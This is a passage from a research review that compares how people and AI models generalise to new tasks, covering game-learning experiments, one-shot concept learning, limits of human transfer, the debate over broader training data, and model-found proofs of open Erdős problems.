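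Liu and colleagues included only completed games, so their study can't explain why people or models fail. They also asked people to prioritise detailed commentary over speed. These players averaged about 950 actions per game, while the official human baselines for the same 25 games average 685. The two averages weight the games differently, but the gap is another sign that the baseline is stricter than typical play. The researchers counted 593 mistaken beliefs about the rules in the models' games and only 15 in the human ones. This may be because models' written notes contain many definite claims that can turn out to be wrong, while people leave many thoughts unspoken.

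In Learn2Play Bench, people changed their approach between attempts more than Claude Opus 5 did. Successive attempts by the three best people in each game had an average similarity of 0.54, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.66 for the model with six ways of recording experience. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the model. But the human figure is based on only 39 drops, so this difference could easily be chance.

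In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on simple grid games with hidden rules. They used data from 32 people who had played in a brain scanner, and tested eight open reasoning models on text descriptions of the same games. The models also received a general description of how such games work. People solved 75 percent of the levels, and the best model solved 65 percent. The number of steps before the first win on a level followed a similar distribution for people and most of the models. Reinforcement learning agents that started from scratch needed far more experience.

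After the first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did it, so it isn't a general difference between people and models.

Botos and colleagues also used the models' internal activity to predict the participants' brain activity. These predictions were about ten times better than those from the reinforcement learning agents and more than six times better than those from untrained networks of the same design. Further tests linked this success to how the models represented the current state of the game, not to their reasoning or planning. People and models may therefore represent a game similarly but choose their next moves quite differently.

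## Where human adaptability comes from and where it stops

People who try an unfamiliar game already know a lot about games and about the world that most games imitate. Researchers have three main explanations for how people adapt so quickly: they may bring useful prior knowledge, build explicit theories of a new situation, or be unusually good at learning from very few examples. These explanations are compatible, since prior knowledge can narrow the range of theories or concepts worth considering.

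### Removing familiar cues from a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers made versions that looked or handled differently but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

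| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 min | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 min | 6.0 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 min | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 min | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 min | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 min | 14.8 |
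| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 min | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 min | 40 |

Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did when the objects were plain blocks. With all visual cues missing, people explored almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay to keep them playing. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because it presumably leaves out those who quit.

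Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered versions were simply harder to see by training a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and most of the changes made no significant difference to it. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards treating similar-looking things in the same way. This inductive bias is much weaker than the ones people start with.

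Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. The second place is less certain because the version that tested similarity also disguised the empty space. Disguising the empty space alone had added 2.9 minutes to the original time, and removing similarity added another 2.9 minutes, so the two cues look equally important.

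The researchers also note that infants seem to acquire these priors in the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects by two months. This is suggestive, but the ranking has only four places and the last two are roughly tied, so a random order would match it one time in twelve.

Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another game, a robot and a princess stood in an open space with hidden rewards. The 30 human players relied on a shortcut from earlier games and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

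### Learning a game by building a theory

A player who knows that objects matter still has to learn what a particular object does. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues suggest that people do this by building a theory of the game. They wrote a program, EMPA, that learns in this way.

An EMPA theory describes how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. In one theory, for example, the player can push blue blocks, red blocks are deadly, and the player wins when no green blocks remain. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA starts by giving them all equal probability and updates the probabilities as it plays. It explores by bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, and it plans its moves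 by simulating them with the most probable theory.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They also tested two reinforcement learning agents, DDQN and Rainbow, that learned each game from scratch by trial and error. The learning curves were very different:

| Game | EMPA | DDQN |
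|---|---|---|
| Bait | All five levels in under 1,000 steps, like the median person | Two levels after 250,000 steps, then no more |
| Zelda | All levels within 500 steps, like people | Four levels after 100,000 steps, then no more |
| Butterflies | All five levels within 1,000 steps, like the best people | Four levels after as few as 20,000 steps, then no more |

DDQN had a million steps in each game. To compare players across games, the researchers used a measure of learning efficiency:

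$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who completes all five levels of Bait in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Completing two levels in 250,000 steps gives 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

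These ratios are a poor guide to the difference between people and today's language models. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, while the two agents were still acting at random at that point. Tsividis and colleagues say they included the agents to show how much background knowledge and planning help, not as serious models of human learning. In more recent grid-game experiments by Botos and colleagues, most pretrained reasoning models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time.

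EMPA also had advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it built its theories in the language the researchers had used to write the games. The right theory was therefore nearly always among those it could build. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well.

The experiment shows that a learner with a suitable set of theories can learn as quickly as a person, but it is weaker evidence that people learn in the same way. Some of their behaviour was similar, as both people and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. But the people who thought aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 often had much vaguer theories than a program like EMPA needs. Language models in the Schema harness also build theories of a game,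 which they write as code and test against their past moves.

### Concepts from a single example

The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal", "white" or "running". One example fits many concepts, just as a finite training set fits many rules. Yet people, including young children, can learn a visual category from a few examples, and sometimes from one, according to the review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024).

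In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, researchers showed people one invented shape at a time and asked them to draw new members of the same category. Seventeen people made 12 drawings for each of eight shapes. When others compared a drawing with a deliberate copy, they judged the copy more faithful to the original 95 percent of the time, which suggests the drawings were not just poor copies. Another group matched drawings to the original shapes with 86 percent accuracy, against 12.5 percent for guessing. Accuracy was still 79 percent for the drawings least like the originals.

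The eight categories had no correct definition, so this accuracy measures how well people agree with one another. They evidently share inductive biases about which features matter. For example, they kept straight-edged shapes straight-edged and often changed the size or direction of individual parts. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (Zhou, Feinman and Lake, 2024), people who learned categories of "alien figures" tended to assume that rotating a figure or attaching its parts differently did not change its category. Such assumptions help only when they are true of the category.

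Models have improved at similar tasks. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, with 20 examples of each, used to test learning from one example. By 2024, deep learning models were close to optimal at recognising a character from one example, according to *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024). Drawing new examples was harder. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (2022), Boutin, Singhal and colleagues found that one family of image generators produced recognisable characters that were too alike, while another produced varied characters that were harder to recognise. With the right settings, some models came close to the human balance between variety and recognisability. However, they had trained on other characters from the same alphabets, so the test characters were new but not very different from those they had seen.

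In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) tested current models with one positive example of a concept and a few negative ones. Suppose the positive example is a cat-shaped figure with a furry texture and a striped pattern. There are seven possibilities, because the concept could be any one of these attributes or any combination of them. A negative example that is furry and striped but not cat-shaped rules out "furry", "striped" and "furry and striped". The four that remain all involve the cat shape. If the model also knows that a single attribute defines the concept, only "cat-shaped" is left.

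With that information, and the names of the three kinds of attribute, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4 percent and GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6 percent. The best open model scored 67.1 percent. The score averages accuracy on images that belong to the concept and images that don't, so guessing gives 50 percent. Ogata and colleagues report that even the leading models did substantially worse without the extra information. Part of that drop may come from ambiguity in the task rather than poor reasoning, because a smooth, cat-shaped figure could then reasonably count as inside or outside the concept. Models also had trouble telling newly described species from their close relatives, which the researchers attribute mainly to perception.

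*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people by giving an object an invented name and asking whether an altered version could have the same name. Changes of shape affected the answers of both people and models more than changes of texture did. But the models applied the name to altered objects that people said should not have it. The five models tested were small or older ones, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

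### Finding a new use for an object

Using a familiar object for an unfamiliar purpose is another test of learning from little evidence. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), people and models had to choose an object to replace the usual tool. For holding hot coffee, for example, a plant pot is better than a coffee lid, although the lid is more closely associated with coffee. Early language models tended to choose the lid. Choosing by association is a shortcut that can fail, because objects that often appear together in text can't always replace each other.

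When asked to choose a replacement for the usual tool, adults chose a suitable object 95.7 percent of the time and children 85.2 percent. GPT-4 later scored 75.9 percent on this task, but it did about as well as people (83.3 against 84.9 percent) on an imitation task, which involved choosing the object that goes best with the usual tool. The researchers took these results as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) objects that the gap between adults and children (10.5 points) was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4 (9.3 points), yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. In the paper's own tests, GPT-4o matched people when it wrote a chain of thought. The human advantage on this kind of task was therefore small by 2024, when GPT-4o appeared, and we shouldn't assume that it still exists.

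### The amount of language a child hears

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Hart and Risley (1995), in *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, estimated that children hear about 13 to 45 million words by age four, depending on their family's social class. The range is rough because they extrapolated it from monthly recordings of 42 families. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, put the total at under 100 million words by age 13.

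Olmo 3 7B, by comparison, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is 4.4 trillion words, which is 44,000 times BabyLM's upper limit and between 100,000 and 340,000 times what Hart and Risley's four-year-olds had heard.

These ratios don't measure how much better children learn. The model also learns from legal texts, computer code and many languages, and a teenager can't answer most of the questions it can. Children also have sources of evidence that a word count leaves out, because they see, touch and do things, and people respond to what they say. Counted in raw bytes, the signal from a young child's eyes may well be larger than a language model's training text, though much of it is repetitive. But sight can't be essential to learning language, since blind children learn it too.

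### Evolution as a kind of pretraining

One reply to the data gap is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because natural selection has shaped animal brains for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, evolution corresponds to pretraining and childhood to fine-tuning, so comparing a child's experience with a model's whole training set is unfair. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, likewise attribute people's ability to learn from little data to strong priors that come from "evolution, experience, or both", but they do not try to separate the two.

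The main objection is that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and recording even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Evolution therefore can't have passed on a trained brain the way a developer passes on a file of weights.

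Evolution could pass on a compact set of instructions for building a brain that learns some things easily. Zador (2019), in *A Critique of Pure Learning*, calls the genome's small size a bottleneck and suggests that it favours general wiring rules over detailed solutions. Similarly, small transformers can keep a general solution if they lack the capacity for a specialised one. Evolution is therefore more like designing a network's architecture and learning method than like pretraining it.

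Another objection is that evolution receives much less informative feedback than pretraining, which corrects a model after every token. Selection only affects how many offspring an animal leaves. Evolution also can't have prepared anyone for arrow keys or for keys that open doors in video games. Reversing the arrow keys in Dubey and colleagues' game raised the average completion time to nearly three minutes, and the habit of using them the normal way must come from experience. An expectation that the world consists of objects is more likely to be inherited, though even two-month-old infants have had some experience of seeing.

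### Limits of human transfer

In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether practice at one task helps with many others, as it should if people have a general ability to carry skills into new areas. People practised estimating the areas of rectangles until they were good at it, but improved much less on other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice transfers only as far as two tasks share elements.

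People can also fail to use knowledge they already have. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about a patient with a tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In this line of experiments, about 10 percent of people found this solution without help. Others had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About 30 percent of them solved the puzzle, and about 75 percent did so once they heard the story might help.

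Most people therefore understood the story well enough to use it, but didn't notice that it was relevant. The weaker coding agents in the Brainfuck experiments had a different problem, since advice about writing a generator was not enough for them. Gick and Holyoak later found that people noticed the analogy more often after comparing two such stories than after reading one. This resembles the effect of task diversity in models, because a second story with different details makes it easier to see what the two have in common.

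Lengthy training does not seem to produce broad transfer either. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) reviewed meta-analyses of whether chess, music or working-memory training improves general mental abilities or school results. The average benefits were small, and shrank to almost nothing when the comparison group had done another engaging activity. This suggests much of the apparent benefit came from expectations or from taking part in something new. But the programmes lasted weeks or months, so the result doesn't rule out broad benefits from years of varied education.

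Familiar content can interfere with reasoning that should depend only on an argument's form. For example, the argument "all dogs are animals, and some animals bark, so some dogs bark" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, because the animals that bark might not be dogs. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found that people accepted about 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10 percent of those with unbelievable ones.

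Language models make similar errors. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that models of the time also reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was believable. GPT-4 likewise did worse when Wu and colleagues used premises that contradict common sense. People's accuracy drops too, so such a drop can't show on its own that a model lacks a human ability to reason. Content effects may be smaller in the reasoning models of 2026, just as people do better when they have time to think.

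### Measured and assumed advantages

The best-measured human advantage is that people learn games faster than agents that start from scratch, but pretrained models have removed much of that gap. It is also well established that children need less language than language models do, although how much less depends on what counts as data. It is less clear whether people still learn visual concepts or find new uses for objects better than the leading models do, because the direct comparisons used older models.

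Other human advantages are plausible but largely untested. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game *Frostbite* could switch to a new goal with little or no extra practice. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that a child could decide to lose a game as fast as possible. Most people could surely switch goals like this, but neither work measured how well they do it, and a current model might manage it too. The claim that human priors are mostly inherited is also an assumption, because experiments on adults can't separate what people inherit from what they learn.

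The evidence better supports the view that people handle new tasks by drawing on broad experience than the view that they can generalise far from narrow experience. In Tsividis and colleagues' study, people learned games with no recognisable pictures within about 1,000 actions, but they could still see distinct objects and expect blocks of the same colour to behave alike. When Dubey and colleagues removed these cues as well, people explored almost at random. Some of what people bring to a new task may be inherited, and they can reason their way to solutions they have never seen. But like generative models, they depend on the task having something in common with what they already know.

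## Whether broader training data removes the limit

If success on a new task depends on what a learner already knows, developers could train models on more kinds of task. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel discussed this remedy with Sutskever, a founder of Safe Superintelligence. They were trying to explain why a model that does well on hard programming tests may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Patel suggested that developers could either keep adding training environments until models also learned good judgement about software, or find a way of training that carries over from one environment to others.

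### Coverage and its critics

The case for adding environments, which we can call the coverage argument, has three premises:

1. Training data and training environments can cover nearly every kind of task that people want models to do.
2. A model trained on so many tasks learns general methods along the way.
3. Those methods are good enough for the tasks that remain.

If all three are true, little of practical importance stays outside the training distribution. Developers seem to act on this argument. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments for reinforcement learning. He also said that companies liked to scale up pretraining because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model, while money spent on research might produce nothing.

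Sutskever himself is a critic. The sceptical argument also has three premises:

1. New tasks will keep arising, however many the training data cover.
2. Each extension of the data helps less than the one before.
3. High scores on covered tasks can hide weak generalisation.

On this view, developers need a better learning method, and more data will not substitute for one. Sutskever said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that developers take inspiration from published tests when they design environments, perhaps without meaning to, which would raise scores more than usefulness. He also doubted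 that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Chollet warned in 2019 that unlimited training data can produce almost any level of skill, which is an older version of the third premise.

Sutskever considered the reply that evolution prepared people to learn quickly. He credited Yann LeCun with the point that people learn to drive in about ten hours, and accepted that inherited vision might explain this. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us to learn them. He concluded that people may have a better learning method. That doesn't quite follow, because a programming student can also draw on years of language, games and schooling.

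### Stored answers or general procedures

A model can answer a mathematics question by recalling the answer from its training data or by applying a method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this difference in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the model's answers.

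The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation:

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here ∇L(x) describes how the loss on document x changes with each weight, and ∇f describes how the log probability of the model's answer changes. H is the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move if the document counted for more. Influence is high if the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable.

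The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a reasoning question, even when it was somewhere among the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope calculation also tended to help with others that used different numbers, a pattern that did not appear for factual questions. The most influential documents for slopes often set out the method in formulas or code.

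This is good evidence that the models were not just looking up answers. It supports the coverage argument's second premise, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that training data that demonstrate procedures well may not have to cover every case. But the researchers chose simple problem types that the models already solved at least 80 percent of the time. The documents also demonstrated the procedure each question required, so the models were applying a known method to new numbers. Dziri and colleagues' multiplication experiments had shown how such a method can fail on larger problems.

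Estimates of influence are also indirect, but *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea by experiment, training models on abstract procedures before any ordinary text. This improved their later training on language, code and mathematics, so at least some of what a model learns from procedures carries over to quite different content.

### Training on hundreds of games

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, tested coverage more directly. They turned 568 browser games into environments that measure progress automatically, and kept 50 for testing. Two kinds of player produced training data on the other 518: a model that chose each action from screenshots, and a program that a coding agent had written for the game. The researchers then fine-tuned small open models on 307 hours of this play.

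They also tested the models on GameWorld, a collection of 34 games, none of which are in the training set. The table gives average progress towards the goal of each task.

| Player | 50 unseen games | GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 31.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, without this training | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| People | 69.4% | 82.6% |

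The gains are large and extend to games from another source, so the model learned more than the solutions to its training games. But what it learned may be fairly basic. Part of the improvement came from holding down keys for the right length of time. In one running and jumping game, a smaller model's progress rose from 12.3 to 92.5 percent after training, and the share of its key presses with a set duration rose from 1 to 47 percent. That skill is useful in many games, but it is not a way to work out unfamiliar rules.

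Part of the gain also depended on the model reasoning in writing before it acted. Training raised the nine-billion-parameter model's GameWorld score by 23 points when it could do this, but only from 28.7 to 33.9 percent when it could not. Training on games therefore seems to have made an existing ability more useful.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, with written thoughts switched off. The scores are for the 50 unseen games.

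| Training examples | Four billion weights | Nine billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 1.56 million | 23.4% | 28.6% |

The smaller model gained 8.5 points from the first 100,000 examples and only 2.2 from the next 1.46 million. The larger model gained 5.0 and then 7.4 points, so each later example helped it less too, but the later examples helped it much more than they helped the smaller model. This agrees with the sceptics' second premise, as does the finding of Udandarao and colleagues that image models need about ten times as many examples of a concept for each equal gain in score. However, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of examples and not the number of games, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding different games helps more than adding play from the same ones. The small regression experiments on task diversity suggest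 that it would.

A program can also generate an unlimited number of new games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 card games with betting, each with its own deck, rounds and scoring rules. In the 27 games for which they could calculate perfect play, the leading models were competitive against it, while weaker models lost. No model could have memorised the strategy for a newly generated game. But as Shadarevian and colleagues point out, models could still use general knowledge of strategy, and poker is common in training data. The result is therefore evidence that models can generalise to tasks related to those in their training data, not that they can succeed at unrelated ones.

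### How much coverage is enough

Diminishing returns don't by themselves refute the coverage argument, because people need some tasks far more often than others. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the k-th most common comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k. The table shows how much of the demand a model covers if it has learned only the most common kinds.

| Kinds of task covered | Share of all kinds | Share of demand |
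|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% |

Each tenfold increase adds the same 16 percentage points. A company selling an assistant might be pleased with 84 percent, while a critic could point out that 90 percent of task types are still missing. Much of the disagreement is about which share matters. Rare tasks can also be unusually valuable, since scientific discovery consists largely of doing things nobody has done before.

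### Outperforming the people in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate people can outperform them. They trained small transformers on records of chess games between players below a certain rating. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models both reached a rating of about 1500.

Three hypothetical players face positions with four possible moves, one of which is best. One player specialises in openings, another in the middle of the game and the third in endings. Each always finds the best move in their own speciality and picks at random elsewhere. If the three kinds of position are equally common, each player chooses the best move half the time.

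A model that imitates all three learns the average of their choices. In any position, the best move has a probability of (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and each other move about 0.17. A model that picks moves with these probabilities is also right half the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting, plain imitation can never beat the best player.

The improvement comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable option. At temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

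$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

| Temperature | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% |
| Close to 0 | 100% |

At a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a vote among the players. The best move always gets the specialist's vote, while the random votes are spread evenly over all four moves. The model therefore plays perfectly, although no player in its training data picks the best move more than half the time.

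Voting works only if people make different mistakes. If two of the three players always make the same bad move, that move has a probability of at least two thirds, and a low temperature makes the model choose it every time. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that models failed to exceed their sources when the data were less diverse.

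So a model can perform better than the examples it was trained on. But in this example, every good move was already in the data, and the model only filtered out the bad ones. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this removal of errors from two other ways a model can outperform the individual experts it learned from, which are picking the right expert for each question and generalising to skills that none of them had. Only generalising to new skills would take the model beyond the experts' combined abilities.

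### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are the hardest test of whether a model can generalise beyond its training data, because the data can't contain a solution that nobody has found yet, but someone has to check that no solution has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, had missed.

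On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. But such announcements usually leave out failures, and outsiders can't tell how much people helped or what the attempts cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the list of problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and he considered interesting and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

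| Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed budget | 2 of 68 |
| Each of the other four models, fixed budget | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 of 68 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 |

The additional attempts had larger budgets and varied set-ups. Together with the benchmark run, they cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026), which credits many of the solutions to the collection of proofs that OpenAI released in October.

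One of the five problems concerns sets in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is only 7. Erdős, who worked on the problem in 1931 when he was 18, conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

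OpenAI's October release was much larger. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but OpenAI acknowledged that the others may contain errors. On 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

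Some press reports said an independent group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times Australia says the group advised on the release and has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI also kept its prompts private. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can reproduce them. That doubt concerns how the model found the proofs, since a Lean proof of the right statement is correct regardless of its source.

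The solutions to problems on Bloom's list are the strongest evidence, because he chose the problems before the release and Epoch AI links to OpenAI's Lean proofs. Mathematicians still have to check the claims in the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof.

### Known techniques in new combinations

Correct solutions to open problems may still consist of familiar parts. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the later paper called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". But Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

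The individual steps of an original mathematical proof are probably inside the training distribution, but their combination is new. If mathematics had only 1,000 techniques, there would be about 41 billion ways to choose four of them, so no training set could cover all the combinations. A model that finds a useful new combination has generalised compositionally.

These results therefore support the coverage argument's claim about general methods more than its claim that data can cover everything. They also weaken the argument that models will fail because new tasks keep arising, since a new task may need only old techniques. They don't establish that models can invent a fundamentally new technique. Adamczewski and Bloom say it can take experts time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work, and nobody had fully digested the five solutions when they wrote.

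### What search and checking contribute

A model can find a correct proof through search even if it is extremely unlikely to produce one in any single attempt. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct choices in a row, and the model makes each correctly 10 percent of the time. It would need 10²⁰ complete attempts on average. If a program could confirm each choice separately, the model would need ten tries per choice on average, or 200 in total, because checking would stop errors from building up.

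The proof checker Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it leads towards the final proof. The model still has to propose useful steps often enough for the search to succeed. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem on all six attempts, but 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. A checker also gives the model outside information, so a proof that the model repairs after error messages is partly the result of adaptation.

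Formal checking also has drawbacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof of the May result was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. A model may therefore fail the benchmark even if it has found the right argument. Mathematicians also still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

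### Where the arguments still conflict

There is now good evidence that models learn general methods and that each additional example helps less, and these two findings are compatible. ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months, so diminishing returns have not prevented fast progress while developers have kept adding data and improving their methods.

It is much less certain that training can cover nearly everything people need. Games and formal proofs are unusually favourable cases, because a program can score any number of attempts. In Patel's example, a researcher teaches students by talking to them and showing them work, and there is no such score. Nor is there one for choosing a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

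Sutskever's comparison with people is also unsettled, and he made it before the models of 2026 appeared. On Jiang and colleagues' 50 unseen games, people playing for the first time completed 51.8 percent of the tasks, while the best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 41.1 percent. People did better even though the games paused to give the models time to think but did not pause for people. But the same generation of models has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with uniformly weak generalisation.

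The claim that models score highly despite generalising weakly is the hardest for outsiders to test, because developers don't disclose their training environments. A useful experiment would keep the total amount of training fixed, vary only the number of different environments, and test the models on a kind of task absent from all of them. If scores on that task kept rising with the number of environments, the coverage argument would be much stronger.
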